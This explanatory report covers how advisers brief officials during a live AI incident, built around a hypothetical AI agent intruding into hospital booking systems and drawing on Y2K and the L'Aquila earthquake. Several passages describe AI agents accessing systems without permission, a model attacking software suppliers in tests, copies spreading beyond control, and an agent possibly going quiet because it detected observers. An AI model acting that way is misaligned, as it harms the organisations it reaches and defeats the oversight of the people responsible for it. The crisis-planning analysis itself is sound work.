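# How technical advisers should brief officials during a live AI incident

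## Live AI incidents and the people who advise officials

Crisis advice means telling officials, during an emergency, what experts know about it and what the government can still do. States have organised such advice for decades around floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, and AI is a recent addition. Muncaster reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) that by October 2026 advanced AI models had hacked into a series of organisations, including governments, during testing, and that Britain's AI minister was promising better ways to contain such events. The adviser who briefs a minister on the next one will probably know very little about it at first.

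Suppose it is four o'clock on a weekday afternoon. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out computer tasks on its own, has logged in to a hospital's booking system without permission. The company that built it noticed an hour ago and has switched off the copy it knows about. Nine other hospital groups use the same booking software, and security staff have checked two of them and found nothing. By five, a senior civil servant has to tell the health secretary whether to order all nine to disconnect. Disconnecting would cut the agent off if it is there, but would cancel several thousand appointments either way. The civil servant asks how far the agent has spread, and nobody in the building knows.

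An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm, or in which the system reaches other systems that nobody meant it to reach. The incident is live when officials must make decisions before anyone knows its cause, its extent or when it will end. "Officials" here means ministers and senior public servants, whether they take the decision or put it to someone who does. A technical adviser is a person or body that tells officials what experts know and what the options are, but has no power to decide. The developer is the company that built the AI system, and it usually holds the logs (the automatic record of what the system did) and most of the other evidence.

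An AI incident is not always an emergency. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis management manual, defines an emergency as an event that causes or may cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. A single intruder in one booking system might fall well short of that. Officials often need help first with deciding whether an incident is an emergency. When in doubt, the government says it prefers to activate its crisis response and stand it down later if it wasn't needed.

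### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

"We don't know" can mean several things, and they call for different responses.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" to describe situations in which the odds are known. Say a benefits office uses a model to check claims, and two years of audits show that it wrongly rejects 3 in every 1,000. If the model handled 40,000 claims over a weekend without supervision, the office probably owes money to about 120 people, which is a problem an official can plan for.

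The hospital case is one of uncertainty, because advisers can list the possible outcomes but don't know the odds. They agree that the agent could spread through the software the hospitals share, and that a password that works in one hospital may work in the next. But they have too few similar events to calculate a frequency, so any figure such as "30 per cent" is a judgement, and the official should treat it as one. Checking the remaining seven hospital groups would quickly reduce the uncertainty.

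Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. Suppose the agent goes quiet at half past four. One specialist thinks a fault in the test software caused its behaviour, and that switching off the original ended the incident. Another thinks the model was pursuing its task by any route it could find, and stopped because it detected people looking. The first specialist takes continued silence as good news, while the second would expect the same silence from a hidden agent. More monitoring will not settle this by five o'clock, and the two may also disagree about how many cancelled operations a margin of safety is worth.

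The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), which covers scientific advice in emergencies, gives some help in telling these situations apart. Under it, advisers should be ready to tell ministers how many experts agree (all, most, some or few), where any disagreement comes from, and why they are not more certain. The reason for the uncertainty is easy to leave out when time is short, but it is probably the most useful part. If advisers are unsure because nobody has checked seven hospital groups, the official can send more people. If they are unsure because specialists dispute what the agent was doing, the official needs an option that would be tolerable whichever specialist is right.

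### False reassurance and fatalism

An adviser can mislead a minister here without saying anything untrue.

At four o'clock, an adviser might accurately tell a minister, "We have no evidence that the agent has reached other hospitals." The statement would be just as accurate if nobody had looked. A minister in a hurry will hear that the other hospitals are clean, and may tell the public so. This is false reassurance, which means telling people they are safer than the evidence shows. The adviser could instead say, "We have checked two of the nine and found nothing; we expect results from four more by seven." This rests on the same facts but makes clear that most of the hospitals have no results yet.

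Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome, and it leads people to do nothing. It can start from a sentence such as "If someone has copied the model, we cannot get it back." That may be true, but the copy is only part of the danger. Officials can still have hospitals change passwords, close the hole the agent used and warn the staff who would notice it first. An adviser can list these steps immediately after the news about the copy without softening that news. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, followed this order when he spoke as AI minister about openly distributed models. He said they "make it impossible to be an isolated island", then described British plans to work with other countries on technical standards. The plans may not be equal to the problem, but they give listeners something to debate.

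### Who might be in the room

No single adviser is likely to see all of an AI incident, so the official has to know which part each adviser can see.

Britain's government chief scientific adviser, currently Angela McLean, reports to the prime minister and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* quotes John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, describing it as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". The adviser knows which experts to ask and how much weight to give their evidence, but should not be expected to have first-hand knowledge of AI agents. Patrick Vallance and his two immediate predecessors, for example, all had backgrounds in medical science.

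The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), usually chaired by the chief scientific adviser, advises the British government in a crisis but does not make decisions or set policy. SAGE is a standing arrangement, but its experts change with the emergency and even from one meeting to the next. Its strength is that it can bring together people from very different fields, such as a network engineer, a hospital manager and a psychologist. Its page *About us* lists eleven activations between 2009 and 2024, for diseases, floods, an earthquake, volcanic ash, a damaged reservoir and a nuclear accident, but none for an AI incident. SAGE also takes time to gather because, as the UK government acknowledges, eminent experts are difficult to assemble quickly. The chief scientific adviser can, however, call a "precautionary" meeting before ministers ask for one. Only members with security clearance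 can see secret intelligence directly.

An AI testing institute knows the models better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, studies leading systems before and after their release and has more than a hundred technical staff. In an incident it can tell officials what a model is capable of and how it has behaved in trials. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software suppliers without permission more often than the company's earlier models had. That finding is a good reason to look for the same behaviour in the hospitals, but it doesn't show where the agent is. AISI's knowledge also depends on access that others can withdraw. According to Muncaster, the Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models, and AISI had only recently resumed its tests. Occasionally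 the institute will be involved in the incident itself, and officials would then want a second opinion from somebody else. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own cyber tests.

A cyber security agency, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, starts with the affected networks. Its staff know how intruders move through networks, and with the victims' help they can trace which machines the agent touched. They can do this only where victims have kept records and given them access. Those records may show what the agent did but not why, which is what the two specialists in the hospital case disagree about.

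The developer's staff can read the logs, rerun the model and switch off the copies on their own servers, and nobody else in the room can. They cannot see a copy running on someone else's hardware. Their employer also has financial and legal interests at stake, which gives officials a reason to ask how they know what they report, even if they are being honest.

### How a COBR meeting uses advice

When an emergency is too big for one department, the British government can call a meeting of COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms in Whitehall. It grew out of an emergency centre that dates from a review after the 1972 miners' strike, according to the Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)*. At ministerial level it is a Cabinet committee, so its decisions bind the whole government. The prime minister or another minister usually chairs it, and attendance depends on the crisis. It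 can decide quickly with little information. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it closed British airspace immediately, and the cabinet secretary chaired it until ministers could arrive.

SAGE typically meets before COBR, where the chief scientific adviser has to present the full range of SAGE's views, including those from fields outside the adviser's own. Ministers weigh the science against legal, economic and intelligence advice, which they receive separately. They also work from a single shared summary of the situation, so that everyone uses the same figures. The UK government wants papers for the meeting to be short, to give the benefits, disadvantages and risks of what they propose, and to state clearly what ministers have to decide. Officials who run the meeting may refuse a paper that doesn't meet these requirements, or write their own note in its place. If an adviser submits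 four pages on the limits of the data without setting out a decision, a generalist may therefore summarise them overnight. SAGE can also submit papers that set out possible solutions with their pros and cons. During Covid-19, there was disagreement about whether it should also say which option it prefers.

Under the government's model timetable for a crisis, ministers meet with information that is about two hours old. From the second day onwards, departments send in their afternoon reports five hours after the start of the cycle, the summary goes out an hour later, and ministers meet an hour after that. A two-hour delay hardly matters when the crisis is a rising river, but it might when the crisis involves software, so an adviser would do well to put a time on every finding and say what could have changed since. Meetings also take up the energy of the people who attend them. Charles Clarke,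 home secretary during the London bombings of July 2005, warned against COBR "taking up the energies of the key operational people". In an AI incident, everyone may want the few engineers who can read the logs to attend.

In the hospital case, with an hour to go, there may be only a phone call, with no COBR or SAGE meeting. Even when there is more time, some advice doesn't go through these meetings. On 29 November 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

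### Old lessons and new incidents

Most of what governments have learned about crisis advice comes from natural disasters and disease outbreaks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a general account, *Scientific Advice During Crises*, in 2018. It draws on a survey of 18 countries and the European Union, and on a workshop where fifty scientists, policymakers and crisis managers worked through real and simulated cases. The report centres on "sense-making", which means working out what is happening, how large it is, how it might develop, which values are at stake and what remains uncertain. The OECD says advice must be "relevant, timely, trusted and actionable" to help with this. Besides being a good researcher, an adviser needs to understand what it is like to make high-stakes decisions under pressure, and to anticipate what the decision-maker will need next.

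The OECD also distinguishes familiar crises from novel ones. In a familiar crisis such as a storm, government forecasters feed results from known models into procedures that everyone has practised. In a novel crisis, the knowledge is scattered among agencies, universities and companies, and officials may get competing advice. Many countries reported no formal check on the quality of crisis advice and relied on trusted names, academic peer review or consensus. This evidence is testimony from practitioners, which is useful but does not measure whether one way of advising led to better decisions than another. The study also covers only environmental and health hazards. Its conclusions may well apply to AI, and the OECD expected many of them to apply to other fields, but someone needs to check. An AI incident can differ from a flood or an epidemic in at least four ways that affect whether the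 conclusions apply.

A live AI incident can develop within hours. A solar storm can reach Earth 17 to 24 hours after it is detected, which the OECD's study treats as very short notice. An AI agent could work through several networks in that time. Speed alone is not new, since British planners already prepare for a sudden cyber attack on the health service. Late discovery may be the harder problem. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that breaches by AI agents were coming to light months after they happened, and cited an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal. Her company sells security products and so has an interest in the point, but the warning is still useful, because an adviser who assumes that an incident began when they were called will underestimate how far it has gone.

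Software can also be copied. Here an epidemic is a much better guide than a flood, because epidemiologists expect known cases to be only a fraction of the total. The comparison has limits. A copied model can sit on a disk for a year without degrading, but it needs computing hardware to run, and investigators can look for that hardware. When an adviser tells a minister that an incident is "contained", the minister should ask whether this means that the known copies have stopped or that no others exist.

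Unlike a flood, an AI incident may have an intelligent actor behind it, either a person directing the AI or a system that looks for ways around whatever blocks its task. An attacker might read public statements and change course, so officials may have to temporarily withhold advice they would normally publish. Britain faced this problem after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, when, as the Institute for Government notes, the chief scientific adviser had to rely on a smaller circle of experts with security clearance. A smaller group is less likely to leak information, but it also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

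Finally, a private company may hold most of the evidence. Governments also depended on aircraft engine makers when volcanic ash spread over Europe in 2010, and on the operator of the Fukushima plant in 2011, where the OECD judged that information sharing between the company and the government was insufficient. But outsiders can measure radiation from beyond a plant's fence, while the developer's logs may be the only record of what an agent did on its servers. In the hospital case, the belief that the original agent is off rests entirely on the company's word, and the adviser should tell the minister so until somebody else has seen the logs.

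## 1996–2000: the Year 2000 computer problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way many computers stored dates. To save memory, programmers had kept only the last two digits of each year, so a machine might read the "00" of 2000 as 1900. Advisers warned that this could be serious, and governments spent several years and a lot of money preparing for it. Very little then went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the advice was good.

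If a bank lends £1,000 on 1 January 1998 at 5 per cent simple interest, the borrower owes £100 in interest two years later. A program that stores years as two digits subtracts 98 from 00 and calculates the length of the loan as minus 98 years. It might then credit the borrower with £4,900, drop the minus sign and demand £4,900, or stop running. The Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* describes real cases, including a 104-year-old woman who was summoned to kindergarten and credit cards that machines refused because they seemed to have expired in 1900.

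Some Year 2000 failures would occur before 2000 began. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalled working in 1986 for a bank that was installing new accounting software. His manager noticed the two-digit years and predicted that the software would start to fail 180 days before the new year in 2000, beginning with 180-day deposits. Senior staff replied that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The manager resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs.

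Nobody could say how many systems would fail, partly because few organisations knew what systems they owned. The US Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. Chips inside pumps, lifts and telephone exchanges were harder to count, because an owner might not realise that a machine kept a date. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* estimates that the United States had 35 billion such chips, of which at least 1 per cent and perhaps 5 per cent would fail. But a chip could fail by printing the wrong date in a log while the pump it controlled kept running.

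It was also unclear whether failures would spread between industries that depend on each other, as power and telephone companies do. When Anderson asked people in the electricity industry, some thought the central computers would be easy to fix and the equipment in remote substations almost impossible, while others thought the reverse. This disagreement was a case of deep uncertainty. In February 1999, after ten hearings, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it could not predict what would happen on the day because "the data simply does not exist."

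Anderson did know of one reason for calm. In the early 1990s, an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate, in the City of London, wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms, and nobody reported that any had gone out of business. Earlier papers, sponsored by sellers of backup computers, had concluded that an average firm could not survive for long without its machines.

### How the advice reached the top

In the United States, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study in 1996 and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge. In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett wrote to Clinton to complain of a lack of national leadership and suggest a Y2K "czar", according to the Senate committee that Bennett later chaired. Three months later, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, and John Koskinen became its chairman.

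Most of the systems at risk belonged to private companies, so Koskinen worked through their trade associations. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he recalled many associations protesting that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but never organised operations. Lawyers for banks and telephone companies had told them not to share Y2K information with competitors, because they might face antitrust charges or be held liable for mistakes in it. Congress responded in October 1998 with a law limiting the liability of companies that disclosed such information in good faith. The Council eventually had more than twenty sector groups, each under a federal agency.

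Congress also pressed companies and agencies to prepare. The Senate committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), judged that the letters to companies had helped move the problem from technicians to top management. In the House of Representatives, Stephen Horn issued quarterly report cards on the readiness of federal agencies. In 1998, the federal auditors at GAO advised the Council to choose the most important government services, name an agency to lead end-to-end testing of each, and have the tests independently checked.

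End-to-end testing mattered because a count of repaired systems could mislead. The Office of Management and Budget said agencies had reported 79 per cent of their "mission-critical" systems ready in February 1999 and 93 per cent at a later count. *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999) put the figure at 99 per cent by November, when officials were separately tracking 43 programmes that the public depended on most. A programme can stall even when every government computer works. In January 2000, for example, a fault in a transfer through one bank delayed $50 million of Medicare payments by a day.

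Late in 1998, 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on the problem. Koskinen thought that about half of them weren't sure why they were there. The meeting led to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which opened in February 1999 with World Bank money and passed test results and advice between national coordinators. By June, when more than 170 countries sent delegates to another meeting, nearly all of them had started serious work on the problem.

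### Britain's colour codes

Britain had two Year 2000 watchdogs, which had a poor relationship. The first, Taskforce 2000, was set up at the urging of the Conservative government, with the backing of two business groups. Its director, Robin Guenier, complained that ministers had left the job of warning business to "one man and his cat", The Independent reported. The Labour government that followed set up the second, Action 2000, a company it funded but kept at arm's length.

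In March 1998 the prime minister, Tony Blair, set the aim of "no material disruption" to essential public services. Consultants then identified those services, mapped how they depended on one another, and found 58 main processes in 25 sectors. From October 1998, independent assessors checked each sector against common standards. Action 2000 published the results as colours, which the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) explains. Blue meant the assessors had found no risk of material disruption. Amber meant some risk, with an agreed plan to deal with it, and red meant a severe risk that there might not be time to fix. A fourth code meant the assessors had too little information to judge.

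The fourth code guards against false reassurance. The seven unchecked hospital groups would belong in it.

The argument was mostly about the amber rating. In the first published ratings, 46 per cent of electricity companies were blue, 52 per cent amber and 2 per cent red, according to Tech Monitor. In July 1999, i-FM reported that 97 per cent of the National Health Service and 92 per cent of local authorities were amber. Action 2000's chairman, Don Cruickshank, reassured the public that his staff were watching the work closely. Guenier said that amber was almost the same as red, told Tech Monitor that the ratings were a "very significant fudge", and wanted the organisations named. He had a point about amber, which covered both an organisation with a fortnight's work left and one that had barely begun. But the ratings improved. The water industry went from entirely amber in October 1998 to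 entirely blue by June 1999, and by 21 October only two of the 25 sectors were still partly amber and none was red.

Ministers credited publicity for some of this in the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), arguing that no company wanted others in its sector to see it lagging behind. That is plausible, though most of these companies would presumably have worked faster anyway as the date approached.

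The repairs carried their own risks. In August 1999 London Electricity issued new payment keys to make its prepayment meters ready for 2000. Some of the keys corrupted the meters, and about 2,000 customers lost power for a few days. An adviser who recommends an urgent fix should probably say what happens if the fix fails.

### What to tell the public

By late 1999 officials had to tell people what to expect, and forecasts ranged from trivial to severe. In June 1998 Senator Bennett had said the problem could cause anything from a bump in the road to a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw. Some organisations expected power cuts across whole countries. The international centre forecast many errors with a "moderate" combined effect, E-Commerce Times reported.

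Anderson had given unusually specific odds at a seminar for Cambridge University's departments in July 1998. He put the chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours, at 5 per cent, lesser trouble such as local utility failures at 15 per cent, indirect harm from business failures abroad at 60 per cent, and no measurable economic damage at 20 per cent. He explained that the 5 per cent was only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and meant that serious disruption would quite probably not happen but was worth a contingency plan. If January went badly, he suggested, the university could send its students home and teach the lost term in the summer, as it had done during outbreaks of plague.

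Koskinen had to speak to the whole country, and he reassured people about particular services without promising that nothing would break. In testimony on 4 November 1999, published by the US government as *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, he said that the power grid, telephones, financial networks and main transport systems would make a successful transition, but that "not every system will be fixed". American officials advised households to prepare much as they would for a winter storm, with a few days' food and water. Most people already knew how to do that, and the preparations would do little harm if nothing happened.

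When Action 2000 tried to suggest stockpiling a few weeks' supplies, government press officers immediately rejected the idea, Anderson wrote. He had seen why large stockpiles could be dangerous. One medical practice had begun giving its most vulnerable patients 90 days' medicine instead of 30, which was sensible for one practice, but supplies would quickly have run out if every practice had done the same. Britain had 370,000 people who depended on insulin, much of it from Denmark and the United States. An adviser therefore has to ask what would happen if everyone followed the advice at once.

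The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) concluded that bland assurances did not work and that people gained confidence from details, such as which systems were ready and what would happen if others were not. For example, the UN's aviation body had collected information on each country's airports and air traffic control, but did not open its website to the public until December 1999. In the meantime, some newspapers kept printing stories about planes falling from the sky. Openness had limits, though, as Anderson found when his warnings in 1997 and 1998 got massive coverage but journalists considered his later reassurance boring.

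### The night itself

The American reporting centre worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). It had a staff of 175 to 200. Every sector started as green, and staff would change it to yellow or red only if someone reported a significant problem. This kept the number of messages down, but it also meant that a sector with an unreported problem would stay green. That was reasonable on a night when engineers across the country were at their desks watching for faults, but it would be a poor rule for an AI incident that nobody had noticed yet.

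Britain ran a similar centre and invited journalists to work inside it. Internationally, 159 countries reported their status before and after midnight, but these reports were incomplete. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, had listed no incidents on the international website even though reliable news services had reported some in those countries. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said embarrassment was one reason people abroad kept quiet.

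The committee collected hundreds of faults, though it could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K had caused it. Some were funny. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1900, and a registry office in England recorded newborns as born in that year. Others might have been serious. An American spy satellite system failed at its ground station, dialysis machines broke down in Egypt, and a boiler pump failure in Russia's far east left 8,900 people without heat. Staff quickly corrected most of the faults, and none caused a serious disruption.

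The United States spent about $100 billion to get this result, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $200 billion for private companies alone to $500 billion in total. Britain's Ministry of Defence spent around £150 million.

### What a quiet night proves

In a January 2000 interview for the Office of International Information Programs (2000), Koskinen said the calm showed that the repairs had worked. The Senate committee and the international centre agreed. So did Martyn Thomas (2017), who had led Deloitte's international Y2K consultancy and later audited the work of Britain's air traffic control service. All of them knew the subject well, but they had also run, overseen or sold the effort.

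The Australian economist John Quiggin, however, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. The main evidence for this view is that countries that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Anderson had already noted that British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing, and he wrote that they could not both be right.

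Defenders of the spending have two main replies. One is that late starters got their repairs cheaply because others had already done the hard part. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automatic tools brought it down to a few cents. At those prices, the cost of repairing a program of 500,000 lines fell from at least $500,000 to perhaps $15,000. Late starters could also read which power-station and telephone equipment others had tested and found harmless. Some set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

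The other reply is that poorer countries relied less on computers. This is true, but it cannot by itself explain the gap in spending. The international centre's spending index already allowed for the number of automated systems in each country, and it still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Swedish systems may have been more complicated and more tightly connected, or Bulgaria may have bought its repairs late and cheaply. Sweden may also have overspent.

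Researchers would need to know what happened to unrepaired systems to separate these explanations. The Senate committee's list contains a little evidence of this kind. Some American shops did not install a free update to their card-payment software, and their customers' accounts showed the same charge twice. A small trucking firm in Portland skipped an update and could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrade. So the fault was real, and repairs prevented failures. But the harm in these cases was modest, and they don't show what would have happened if every large bank had done nothing.

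Repair records would help too, if they noted what each fault would have done. Anderson had such records for Cambridge, where more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges had listed their systems. Some equipment needed patches or replacement, but he found no fault that would have seriously harmed the university's work if ignored until January 2000. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. He concluded that the average small business owner who had done nothing was acting rationally. A month earlier, the National Audit Office had listed as a concern the 27 per cent of smaller firms that had an identifiable risk but were not taking every recommended step.

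Comparing similar organisations would be better still. Anderson noticed that his local water company was spending about £30 million, while a similar one in the north of England was spending around a hundredth of that. If the second company had no more trouble than the first, most of the £30 million was probably unnecessary.

On this evidence, both sides seem to be partly right. Payment and accounting programs constantly calculate with dates, and leaving the large ones alone would have been reckless. But the fear about hidden chips was badly exaggerated. Experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, while tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, a rate at least 2,000 times lower. Finding this out took testing, so some of the money that repaired nothing still bought useful knowledge, though it came too late to save much.

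None of this shows whether officials were right to act in 1998, because a single quiet night is consistent with both good repairs and a false alarm. Nor does it show that Anderson's odds were wrong, since he had put the chance of no measurable damage at one in five. It is fairer to judge advisers by whether they used the evidence they had and changed their minds when better evidence came, as Anderson did. In 1996 the possibility of chaos had helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, but when the well was broken in December 1999, he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

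*Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* criticises governments' reasoning about Y2K as part of a shift from asking what is probable to asking what is possible. If a possible catastrophe is enough to justify spending, it is hard to know when to stop. The Senate committee argued that the consequences of doing nothing were too dire to justify a smaller effort, so its defence is open to this criticism. But waiting for reliable odds would have meant waiting until late 1999, too late to repair a large bank's software.

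Governments do not always take warnings this seriously. Phillimore and Davison, in *A precautionary tale* (2002), found it surprising that corporations and governments championed precaution against Y2K when they routinely opposed it on global warming. This may be partly because Y2K had a known date.

### A date nobody could move

Everyone knew when Y2K would happen. Managers could count back from 1 January 2000 to set deadlines for inventories, repairs and tests, and engineers could rehearse the event by setting a test machine's clock forward. When lawyers stopped companies from sharing information, Congress had time to change the law, which it did about eight months after Clinton created the Council. On the night, the people needed to respond were already at work, many of them with plans for running systems by hand.

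The date also made forecasters more honest. The international centre found that national coordinators, who reported on their own countries, almost always predicted the outcome better than outsiders. It thought this was because the coordinators knew the public would hold them to account in January. A developer reporting on its own AI agent may have no such date, and may hope that nobody ever sees the logs.

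Action 2000 could publish the weak points of British industry without increasing the risk, because the threat was a software bug and not an attacker who could exploit the information.

An official in a live AI incident does not have the years to prepare that the Year 2000 problem allowed. At four o'clock in the hospital case, it is too late to start finding out which hospitals share the booking software, who can run appointments on paper, or whether the developer may legally hand over its logs. Somebody has to have settled those questions before the incident, without a known deadline like 1 January 2000 to work towards.

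## 2009–2010: an earthquake, a flu and an ash cloud

Between March 2009 and April 2010, advisers in Italy and Britain faced three emergencies without the years of preparation and known date that advisers on the Year 2000 problem had. In Italy, an official told the public that a long run of tremors posed no danger, and within a week an earthquake had killed more than 300 people. In Britain, planners published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from a new flu that killed fewer than 500 people in its first year. Then ash from an Icelandic volcano drifted over Europe, and British airspace closed for about a week because the only guidance was to avoid the ash.

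### The meeting in L'Aquila

L'Aquila is a medieval city in the mountains of central Italy, and earthquakes largely destroyed it in 1461 and 1703. Small tremors began there in October 2008. Prosecutors later counted 69 in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March, according to *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011). Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, used four home-made detectors to measure radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground, and added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from the readings. At least two of his predictions were false alarms. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 shock hit the city, and the mayor closed a school to check it for damage. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, called the government's commission on major risks to a meeting in L'Aquila the next day.

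The commission gave the department scientific advice and normally met in Rome behind closed doors. This time six scientists talked for about an hour in front of the mayor, regional officials and others. Enzo Boschi, then president of Italy's geophysics institute, complained in a letter that he did not know many of the people in the room. The letter was later quoted in the records of Italy's lower house, the Camera dei deputati.

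The scientists were fairly cautious. When someone asked whether the tremors could lead to a repeat of 1703, Boschi replied that this was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could completely rule it out. The minutes, which Blitz Quotidiano published, also record the view that there was no reason to consider a series of small shocks a precursor of a large one. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, quote this conclusion in English as "a sure precursor". The added "sure" changes the meaning, because small shocks make a large earthquake more likely even though they are not a sure sign of one. Anyone reading the Italian sentence could easily think that the commission had denied any increase in risk.

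Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, was much less cautious with the press. He told television reporters that the tremors were "certainly normal" and posed "no danger", and that scientists kept assuring him the situation was favourable because the ground was continuously discharging energy. When a journalist suggested everyone have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, he made the remarks about danger and energy before the meeting, so he could not have been summarising it. His lawyer said he had only repeated what the scientists told him. Two of the scientists told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the energy theory, and the prosecutor found no mention of it in the minutes.

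The theory is also wrong. Over the long term, an active fault system produces about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. Each step up in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6 earthquake releases about a million times as much as a magnitude 2. All 10,000 small earthquakes together therefore release about 1 per cent as much energy as the large one.

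Nobody corrected him in public. The commission didn't issue its usual formal statement, and Boschi said nobody drew up the minutes until after the earthquake. During the meeting, a local politician had thanked the experts for letting her "reassure" people, and at the press conference afterwards De Bernardinis and the mayor urged everyone to stay calm. Boschi later said the meeting had been meant to calm the population, but the scientists hadn't understood this at the time. He also said nobody had discussed what people should do. This was a serious omission because Franco Barberi, who chaired the commission that evening, had led a survey ten years earlier that found more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake.

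Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, another strong tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, remembered that after every tremor his father used to take the family out to a small piazza, where the children slept in the car. He and his wife discussed doing the same, but he recalled the official assurances and persuaded her to stay in. At 3.32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building and killed his wife and daughter. The earthquake killed 309 people in all and injured more than 1,500. Vittorini's account shows how official reassurance could lead people to abandon a sensible local habit, though nobody can say how many of the victims would have slept outside without it.

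### The trials

In October 2012 a judge in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists of manslaughter. He sentenced each to six years in prison, barred them from public service for life and ordered them to pay about $10.2 million in costs and damages, according to Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014). More than 5,000 scientists had already signed an open letter protesting that the men were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

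The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, replied that he knew this perfectly well. He had charged the defendants with assessing the risk badly and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. The law he cited in *Memoria del P.M* (Procura della Repubblica presso il Tribunale di L'Aquila) did make the commission responsible for evaluating risks and the measures that should follow. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University, refused to sign the open letter, partly because the commission had not reminded residents how to prepare.

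An appeal court cleared the six scientists on 10 November 2014, and Italy's supreme court confirmed their acquittal a year later, as INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records. The appeal judges had cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and suspended it, and the supreme court upheld his conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that this seemed an appropriate criminal outcome.

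It probably was, but advisers should aim higher than avoiding a conviction. The scientists' analysis was of little use to the residents, who heard De Bernardinis's version of it. A short written statement, agreed before anyone left the room, would have given reporters something else to quote. Boschi instead concluded from the prosecution that scientists "have to shut up". If they did, the public would hear only from the officials and people like Giuliani.

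### A hundred times more likely, and still unlikely

Later in April 2009, the Italian government asked an international commission of geoscientists, chaired by Thomas Jordan, what forecasters could usefully do. The commission distinguished predictions, which assert that an earthquake of a certain size will or will not happen in a certain place and period, from forecasts, which give the probability that it will. It found no reliable method of short-term prediction, and *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024) describes predicting the time and place of an earthquake as still impossible.

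Forecasts are possible because earthquakes cluster. Each one can trigger others nearby, and larger ones trigger many more. The effect fades roughly in inverse proportion to time, so ten days after a shock the rate is about a tenth of what it was after one day. Forecasters use a statistical model and data on the latest tremors to calculate the chance of a large earthquake in the next day or week, and they update it as new tremors occur. When an official body publishes the results regularly, this is called operational earthquake forecasting.

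Earthquakes wrecked L'Aquila in 1461, 1703 and 2009, or about once every 275 years, so the chance of one on an ordinary day is roughly 1 in 100,000. Jordan told Hall that after a medium-sized shock during a run of tremors, the risk can rise by a factor of between 100 and nearly 1,000. A hundredfold rise would make the chance for the next day 1 in 1,000, and a thousandfold rise would make it 1 in 100. In 1988 the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues found something similar in three other earthquake-prone parts of Italy. A medium-sized shock there was followed by a major one within several days about 2 per cent of the time, so an official who evacuated a city after every such shock would be wrong about 98 times out of 100.

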